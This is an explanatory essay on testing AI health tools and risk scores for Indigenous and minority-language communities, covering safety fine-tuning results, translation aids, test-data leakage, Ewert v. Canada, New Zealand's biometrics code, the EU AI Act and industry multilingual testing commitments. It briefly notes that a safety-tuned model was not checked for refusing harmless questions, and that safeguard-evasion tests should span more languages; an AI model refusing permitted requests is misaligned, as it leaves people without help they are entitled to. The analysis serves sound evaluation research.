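A local re-evaluation should also track how staff skills change after they start using AI. Serrao and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who had been using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, their detection rate was 22.4%, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. A nurse who has relied on a chatbot for a year might likewise be less prepared when the internet connection fails.

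When the developer updates the model, the clinic can run the same questions on both versions and see which verdicts changed. Suppose the old version passed 188 of 200 questions and the new one passes 179, because the update fixed 3 failures and caused 12 new ones. If fixes and new failures were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so even a drop this small could matter. Speakers should then read the 12 new failures, since one missed emergency could matter more than the other 11.

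### What adapting a system can achieve

If a chatbot fails, the developer or the community may be able to adapt it. Azmi and colleagues tried safety fine-tuning, or extra training on examples of safe answers, on Sailor2. This model for Southeast Asian languages was the least safe of the ten they had tested. They trained it on safe answers that GPT-4o wrote to 2,014 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian, then tested it on 500 other prompts in each of four language varieties.

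| Language variety | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 201 (40.2%) | 35 (7.0%) |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 164 (32.8%) | 29 (5.8%) |
| Javanese | 196 (39.2%) | 45 (9.0%) |
| Sundanese | 178 (35.6%) | 45 (9.0%) |

The improvement carried over to Javanese and Sundanese, although all the training was in Indonesian. Both languages are related to Indonesian and have tens of millions of speakers. Nobody has shown that training in Spanish would have the same effect in Shipibo-Konibo, which is unrelated to Spanish.

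The gains were also smaller for misinformation, the kind of harm that matters most to a clinic. In formal Indonesian, unsafe answers to malicious requests fell from 39 to 1 out of 125, but those involving misinformation fell only from 33 to 15 out of 54. Extra training can more easily teach a model to refuse than teach it facts it lacks.

GPT-4o also graded the results, so the tuned model may have scored better because its answers resembled GPT-4o's. The researchers checked GPT-4o's grades against human grades only in Indonesian, and they did not test whether the tuned model refused harmless questions more often. Choosing another model might have worked better than tuning this one, since Google's Gemma 2 gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of the formal Indonesian prompts without any tuning.

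Communities can also adapt a system without training it. Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025), in *TULUN*, built a tool for Maluk Timor, a health organisation that translates teaching materials into Tetun, the main language of Timor-Leste. Tulun works in three steps:

1. A translation system produces a draft.
2. The software looks up matching entries in Maluk Timor's list of 2,698 medical terms, and similar sentences among its past translations.
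3. A language model revises the draft using both, and the user can see what changed and why.

On 451 sentences held back for testing, the chrF++ score rose from 35.8 for the draft system to 47.9 for Tulun. Most of this gain probably came from the stronger language model, since Gemini 2.0 Flash alone scored 44.6 when given ten example translations. The score may still undervalue the term list, because one wrong drug name hardly changes an average over 451 sentences but could seriously mislead a health worker.

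A term list can also make translations worse. When Merx and colleagues used a general glossary for Rundi, a language of Burundi, the result was 1.3 points worse than the draft system's. The language model had been using glossary entries to replace words incorrectly, and without the glossary its result was slightly better than the draft. An organisation should therefore compare translations with and without its list before relying on it.

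If a tool produces a risk score, a clinic can change the threshold for flagging a patient. Suppose a retinal system flags 40 of 50 diseased eyes and 20 of 400 healthy ones. With a lower threshold, it flags 47 of the diseased eyes and 60 of the healthy ones. The clinic finds seven more diseased eyes but also gets 40 more false alarms, and the community can decide whether the extra journeys to a specialist are worth it.

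### Is local training data always best?

A study of 18 Brazilian hospitals suggests that a hospital's own data is usually the best data for training a model to use there, if the hospital has enough of it. In *Improving the performance of machine learning algorithms for health outcomes predictions*, Wichmann, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) predicted which of 8,477 COVID-19 patients would die, using 22 routine measurements such as age, temperature and blood counts. For each hospital, they compared eight ways of choosing the training data, testing each on that hospital's patients. Training only on the hospital's own patients worked best at 11 of the 18. Adding patients from elsewhere usually made predictions worse, perhaps because the hospitals' patients and treatments differed.

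Some of these wins may be luck, because some hospitals had few patients. But if all eight strategies had been equally good, each would have won at only two or three hospitals.

Manaus, in the Amazon, was an exception. Serrao and colleagues report unpublished results in which models there worked best when they used both local and outside data, and adjusting a model on local examples produced one of the largest gains in the network. They give no figures or explanation. One possible reason is a shortage of local patients, which a small Indigenous community would also face. Neither source reports separate results for Indigenous patients.

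Federated learning lets hospitals combine their data to train a shared model without handing over patient records, because each hospital trains the model on its own computers. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* applies this method to 21 hospitals.

### Why the data used to adapt a system cannot also test it

If a developer trains a chatbot on the clinic's 200 questions and then tests it on the same questions, it can pass by repeating what it has learned, and the score will not show how it would handle a new question. This is why all three projects set some data aside: 500 prompts in *IndoSafety*, 451 sentences in Tulun, and 30% of each hospital's patients in Brazil.

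The problem can arise even without training. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a chatbot's instructions on the same 100 questions and keeps the best. If all ten have a true success rate of 80% and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 86% by luck. Choosing a threshold and measuring accuracy on the same patients causes a similar bias. The developer should choose the version or threshold on one set of data and measure its performance on another.

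The training and test sets also need to be different enough. If one woman's question about a remedy is in the training set and her sister's nearly identical question is in the test set, the chatbot has in effect seen the answer. Testers can reduce this risk by putting all questions from one family, or about one plant, in the same set. Azmi and colleagues split a single pool of prompts, many of them generated from the same examples, so the improvement they found may be smaller on questions from real users.

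Using separate data for adaptation and testing is difficult when a community has little of it. If a community has 300 questions and uses 100 to adapt a chatbot, only 200 remain for the test. One solution is cross-validation, in which evaluators divide the questions into five groups, adapt the system on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each group has been the test. Every question then serves both purposes, but never in the same round. This works well for thresholds and small models, but badly when people adapt the system by hand, because they can't forget the questions they saw in an earlier round.

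The clinic also needs new test questions once the developer has fixed the failures it reported, because the questions that exposed those failures have become adaptation data. They are still useful for checking that the old failures have not returned, but they cannot show whether the chatbot has improved in general.

### Can every community afford this?

Repeating every step for every community would be too expensive, because there are thousands of languages and AI systems are updated often. But much of the expense comes from the trial, which low-risk uses do not need. If writing a question takes ten minutes and two speakers each take five minutes to grade the answer, a 200-question test takes about 67 hours of work. That is a lot for a village with one health worker, but little compared with the work of developing a medical product.

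The Standards do not always require a full local study. When many results from similar settings agree, a small local study may add little and could even mislead. The Perth retinal system had already done well in India and Thailand, so another clinic might only need to test it with the clinic's own camera, measure the share of unreadable photographs, and check its results on a modest number of diseased eyes. A health chatbot in Shipibo-Konibo has no such record, so local evidence matters much more.

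Communities can also share the work. Neighbouring clinics could share questions about common medicines and each add their own. Serrao and colleagues propose regional testing networks, led by Amazonian institutions with Indigenous communities as partners. Developers could help by publishing the result for each question, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends. A clinic could then look up the results for questions relevant to its patients instead of relying on an average.

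Messick accepts that small samples can make some studies impossible, but still asks for a convincing case from the remaining evidence. If a community has too few patients to measure a rare harm, its clinic might rely on difficult test cases, results from similar places and a nurse who checks each answer. If these still leave serious doubt, the clinic should make a smaller claim or choose a less risky use.

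### Does testing delay useful tools?

If a tool works and patients have no other care, some may die while waiting for a local evaluation. Wichmann and colleagues found that models trained at other hospitals still performed acceptably, and suggest using them while a hospital collects its own data. In an emergency such as a pandemic, that may be better than waiting. But they judged performance by how well a model ranked patients by risk. Good ranking could justify using a model to draw a doctor's attention to a patient, but not letting it decide alone who gets a bed.

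The case for speed also holds only if the tool helps, which the test is meant to determine. Serrao and colleagues warn that a failing model could go unnoticed for years in a place with few digital records. Starting with a limited use avoids much of the conflict. A nurse who checks every answer can benefit from the chatbot within weeks, and her corrections can supply the local evidence for wider use.

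### How much evidence for how much risk?

The proposed standard in the table depends on what happens if the system is wrong and whether anyone is likely to notice in time. Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it.

| Use | Likely result of an error | Minimum local evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, appointment reminders | Inconvenience | Speakers try 30 to 50 realistic requests, and users have an easy way to report mistakes |
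| Health information that a nurse checks first | A mistake that the nurse will probably catch | 100 to 200 local questions, two speakers and a clinician as graders, and a check that nurses do notice planted errors |
| Direct advice on medicines or symptoms | Serious harm with nobody there to prevent it | A separate emergency test, a test of the whole product, a limited trial, monitoring, and a re-test after each update |
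| Scores that affect who gets care, such as suicide-risk flags | Missed patients, or lasting consequences for people who never chose to use the system | Enough true cases to measure sensitivity locally, a locally chosen threshold, outside review, and a person who makes the final decision |

The numbers are rough. They should be higher when a system is new to the language or when published results come from very different people, and they can be lower when the same version has already passed in similar communities.

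Different uses of one chatbot can fall under different levels. The clinic could immediately let it give opening hours, have the nurse check its general health information, and block questions about doses until it passes the stricter test. The patient who asks about her plant remedy would then reach the nurse, who could add the question to the next test.

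## What do laws and company commitments require?

Few laws require anyone to show that an AI system works for an Indigenous or minority-language community before using it there. The clearest legal duty comes from a Canadian case about prisoners, and it applies to a single government agency. The closest thing to a general duty is in the European Union's AI Act and takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest. AI companies have promised to test in more languages, but no one can enforce those promises.

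### A prisoner's 18-year complaint

In April 2000 Jeffrey Ewert, who was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, complained about the tests Canada's federal prison service was using to assess him. Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's three recognised Indigenous peoples. The Supreme Court of Canada settled the matter in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018).

The case concerned five tools, one that scores psychopathy and four that estimate the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. They are checklists and statistical scales rather than AI, but they raise the same question as a suicide-risk model because their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Prison staff considered the results when they set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted trips outside and decided whether to recommend parole.

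Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this only meant recording the scores correctly, and two of the nine judges agreed. The other seven held that the duty also covers whether the scores are valid.

The lower courts had disagreed about what Ewert needed to prove. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked at least somewhat differently for Indigenous people but could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that Ewert only had to show that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to check the tools' accuracy, which in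 practice meant showing some reason to doubt the scores.

The service's record made this fairly easy. It had known about the concerns since 2000. It had stopped using some other tools on Indigenous prisoners after researching their validity, but it had done no such research on these five. In 2005 it closed Ewert's complaint, telling him that a review was under way. Two courts then ruled against him, partly because of that review, and the trial judge later found no evidence that the service had ever completed it.

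To keep using the tools, the judgment requires the service to at least research whether they work differently for Indigenous prisoners, and by how much. Depending on the results, the service may have to change how it uses the tools or stop using them. The court staff's plain-language summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018) states the duty more strongly, saying that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates.

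Ewert's constitutional claims failed. To show that the service had limited his liberty arbitrarily, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk. To show the discrimination he alleged, he needed evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. Nobody had done the research that might have provided this evidence, so the same lack of research that helped Ewert under the prison statute counted against him under the constitution.

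He won only a declaration that the service had broken the law. It did not cancel any decision about him or ban the tools, and he would have had to start new proceedings to seek either.

### What Canada has learned since

Government researchers have since tested some of the tools. Lee, Hanson and Blais compared two scales for predicting sexual reoffending, using data on 653 Indigenous and 1,560 White people with a history of sexual crimes. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* reports that there is now enough evidence to justify using Static-99R, a revised version of one of the tools Ewert challenged, but not Static-2002R. As with the two suicide-risk models in the Apache community, only a test on the people concerned could show which tool to trust. Hanson had a conflict of interest because he helped develop both scales, although the study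 did not support using one of them.

The prison service has also studied its Criminal Risk Index, which was not part of Ewert's case. Correctional Service Canada followed almost 25,000 men and published the share who reoffended within three years:

| Score on the index | Indigenous men who reoffended | Non-Indigenous men who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 12% | 5% |
| 8 to 13 | 18% | 13% |
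| 14 to 17 | 28% | 21% |
| 18 to 21 | 34% | 28% |
| 22 or more | 42% | 35% |

The service describes the index's predictive validity as excellent for both groups, which is generous. The AUC was 0.644 for Indigenous men and 0.692 for the others, so the index predicted better than chance for both groups but less accurately for Indigenous men.

In every row, Indigenous men also reoffended more often than non-Indigenous men with the same score, so a single prediction for each score would underestimate their recorded risk. Ewert had feared an overestimate. But recorded reoffending depends partly on how closely police and parole officers watch people, so differences in scrutiny may explain some of the gap. Adjusting the predictions to match these records could send more Indigenous men to higher-security prisons because they were watched more closely.

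Correctional Service Canada and its critics also disagree about what a valid tool should achieve. The service's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2024) defends the scale, which helps set a prisoner's initial security level, on the grounds that it still predicts outcomes for Indigenous men. The Correctional Investigator, the federal prison ombudsman, wants new tools built "from the ground up" that reduce the overrepresentation of Indigenous people in medium and maximum security, according to Indigenous Watchdog's *Summary of Recommendations*. A scale could predict well and still leave that overrepresentation unchanged, so more research on accuracy can't settle which aim should come first.

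The ombudsman had earlier asked the service to hire independent experts to check all the tools it uses on Indigenous prisoners. Indigenous Watchdog quotes part of the service's response, which describes a guide to considering a prisoner's social history. The guide may help staff interpret a score, but it does not test whether the score is accurate.

Results for Indigenous men may not hold for Indigenous women either. Aileen Michel has tried to bring a class action over the security classification of Indigenous women. Schofield (2025) reports in *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive* that in March 2025 the court upheld a refusal to let the case proceed as a class action but allowed her to amend her claim. According to Canadian Lawyer, the parties disputed whether using a flawed tool can violate constitutional rights without proof of harm to each person. If such proof is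 required, prisoners would face much the same problem as Ewert, because someone who sees only her own score can hardly show what score a better tool would have given her.

### Facial recognition in New Zealand supermarkets

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner was more permissive about a facial recognition system that nobody had tested on the local population. The grocery company Foodstuffs North Island used the system in 25 supermarkets from February to September 2024 to spot people on a watchlist. It scanned about 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and deleted 99.999% of the images within a minute, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Privacy commissioner highlights possible benefits and concerns in Foodstuffs North Island’s model*.

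The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025) found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. The intrusion on privacy was high, but the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level, and the trial had reduced serious violent incidents. According to B2B News (2025), the Commissioner also noted that the software came from overseas and had not been tested on New Zealand's population, so any bias against Māori or Pacific people was unknown. He called for improvements, including continuing reviews of the technology, before the company made the system permanent or extended it to more stores.

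Staff approached nine wrongly identified people and asked two of them to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. Nine errors are too few to show whether the system is biased. Suppose one shopper in six is Māori. The expected number of Māori among the nine would be about 1.5 if everyone faced the same risk of misidentification, and about 2.6 if Māori faced twice the risk. That difference is too small to detect in one trial, so a fair check would need a separate test with many Māori faces.

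New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 covers organisations that use technology to analyse faces, voices and other physical features. It took effect in November 2025 and gave organisations already using such technology until August 2026 to comply. Before collecting this data, an organisation must decide whether the processing is proportionate, taking into account the cultural impacts and effects on Māori. Even accurate software can have such effects. For example, *moko*, traditional facial tattoos, can express a person's ancestry, so some Māori may object to a company storing an image of one.

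The Code has legal force. People can complain to the Commissioner, and a case can go to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. But the Code sets no maximum error rate for Māori and no minimum number of Māori that a test must include. An organisation could therefore consider the effects on Māori and judge them acceptable with little evidence of how accurate its system is for them.

### Europe's rule on suitable data

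Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to a general testing standard. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a public benefit or emergency care. The data used to train and test such a system must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the supplier intends it to be used on. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used, as far as its purpose requires. The supplier must check the data for biases and gaps.

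Suppose a company sells a system for ranking emergency patients to hospitals in northern Finland, where some patients are Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. If the company had tested the system only in Helsinki, it would have trouble arguing that its data reflected the setting, even for Sámi patients who speak Finnish.

Patients who speak a Sámi language have less protection because the supplier defines the system's intended use. A company that declares its system suitable only for Finnish and Swedish can probably meet Article 10 without any Sámi data. A hospital would then know that the system was not meant for other languages, but this would not improve care for Sámi-speaking patients. Article 10 usually doesn't cover a general chatbot that people open on their own phones.

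The rule is also not yet in force. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including many medical devices. Once the duties apply, national authorities will be able to fine suppliers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

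### The New Delhi commitments

Leading AI companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on February 19, 2026, during an international AI summit in India. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) lists eleven participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. None is Chinese, although many of the open models that a community could run on its own computer come from China.

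*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to strengthen testing across underrepresented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. The emphasis on the Global South suits Shipibo-Konibo speakers in Peru better than Māori, Inuit or Sámi communities, who live in rich countries.

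The Asia Group mentions a deadline only for the usage data, which the companies are to publish by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It expects them to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, an international scheme in which companies describe their own safety practices. If a company reported there that it had added tests in Hindi and Swahili, nobody could say whether this was enough, because the promise doesn't specify any languages or a passing score.

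Anthropic's example shows how much leeway this leaves companies. At the time of the summit, it announced work with Karya and two other Indian organisations on locally relevant evaluations. But in September 2026, its published tests of harmful requests still covered only seven major languages.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the promise on languages a massive step forward but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want evaluators who are independent of the companies, regular publication of detailed results, and reports back to the communities that helped. They also note that a translated Western health test may include few questions about tuberculosis,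 which is common in India. A company could still keep its promise by running that test in ten Indian languages.

### Should small languages get a smaller test?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a way to divide the work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) deals with severe misuse such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but developers could organise other safety tests in the same way. It suggests three tiers:

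- **Full coverage** for high-priority languages, which developers would choose by number of speakers, available resources, the presence of likely attackers, and variety of scripts and language families.
- **Basic coverage** for additional languages.
- **A minimum safety floor** for low-resource languages, along with targeted research.

The companies say they don't test every language in full depth mainly because there are more than 7,000, too many for any testing programme. Testing each one requires native speakers and subject experts, and few people are both. The Forum recommends using more languages when testing attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because an attacker can use any language, however few people speak it.

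It is reasonable to test some languages before others, although cost alone is not a strong argument for tiers. At the earlier estimate of 67 hours for a 200-question test, one round in 7,000 languages would take about 470,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $23 million, which the largest AI companies could afford. Finding qualified people would be harder, because many languages have no speaker who is also a clinician and some communities will refuse to take part. The tests would also need repeating as models change.

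The order is more open to criticism. Choosing languages by speakers and resources would put Shipibo-Konibo in the lowest tier, although models understand it poorly and a safety result from a larger language is least likely to hold there. The Forum partly recognises this, since it also lists low-resource status and weak safety coverage as reasons to include a language. But it does not set a number of test questions or a passing score for the minimum, so a company could count 20 machine-translated requests as enough. A more useful minimum would be 300 requests written or checked by speakers. If none of them produced a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers would plausibly be no higher than about 1%.

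Tiers based on language would also count Indigenous people who mainly speak English or Spanish as fully covered. A developer would need a second list, of communities and settings, to find the gaps in testing for these people.

The Forum's advice on grading is stronger. It cites the joint government test in recommending that AI judges be checked separately in each language. It also recommends reporting results by language, dialect, type of harm and disagreement among graders instead of as a single score. The Forum wants common rules under which companies publish their methods and overall results but keep sensitive questions private. Secrecy makes sense for questions about weapons, but companies have much less reason to hide how often a chatbot gave the wrong advice about blood pressure tablets.

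### Who can make anyone test?

The five approaches differ most in what happens if nobody does the testing:

| Approach | Who has to act | For whom | Standard | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian prison law after *Ewert* | The federal prison service | Indigenous prisoners | All reasonable steps, including research on the disputed tools | Courts, if a prisoner sues |
| New Zealand's biometrics code | Organisations that use biometric systems | Everyone whose data they process, with particular attention to effects on Māori | Proportionate use, with no set error rate | The Privacy Commissioner and a tribunal |
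| Article 10 of the EU's AI Act | Suppliers of high-risk systems | The people on whom they intend the system to be used | Relevant, sufficiently representative data that suit the setting | National authorities, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| New Delhi commitments | Companies that signed | Speakers of underrepresented languages, especially in the Global South | Stronger testing, with no set amount | Nobody |
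| Frontier Model Forum tiers | Developers that choose to adopt them | Languages in order of priority | Full, basic or minimum coverage, with the minimum undefined | Nobody |

*Ewert* is the most useful model for a general law because it makes the organisation that uses a tool responsible for checking it. A prison service or hospital has the records needed for a test, while a prisoner or patient usually sees only one result. The EU puts the duty mainly on suppliers, who can fix a system but may know little about a particular clinic. A good law would probably need to place duties on both users and suppliers. None of the five gives a community the power to refuse a test or control its data, although the UN Declaration and the CARE principles suggest that communities should have these powers.

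One argument against requiring every supplier to test in every language before selling a product is that some would exclude small languages instead. Speakers of those languages would then lose useful tools along with dangerous ones. A law could limit this by requiring more evidence for riskier uses and letting clinics share results.

The clinic in the Peruvian Amazon can't rely on any of these rules to get its chatbot tested in Shipibo-Konibo. It could write a similar duty into its purchase contract, ideally together with other clinics or the health ministry, since large buyers have more bargaining power. The contract could require the supplier to help pay for a local test, publish the Shipibo-Konibo results separately and give notice of every update. It should also require the chatbot to stop giving medical advice if the test isn't completed by a set date. The prison service in Ewert's case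 had no such deadline and was still using the tools 18 years after he first complained.
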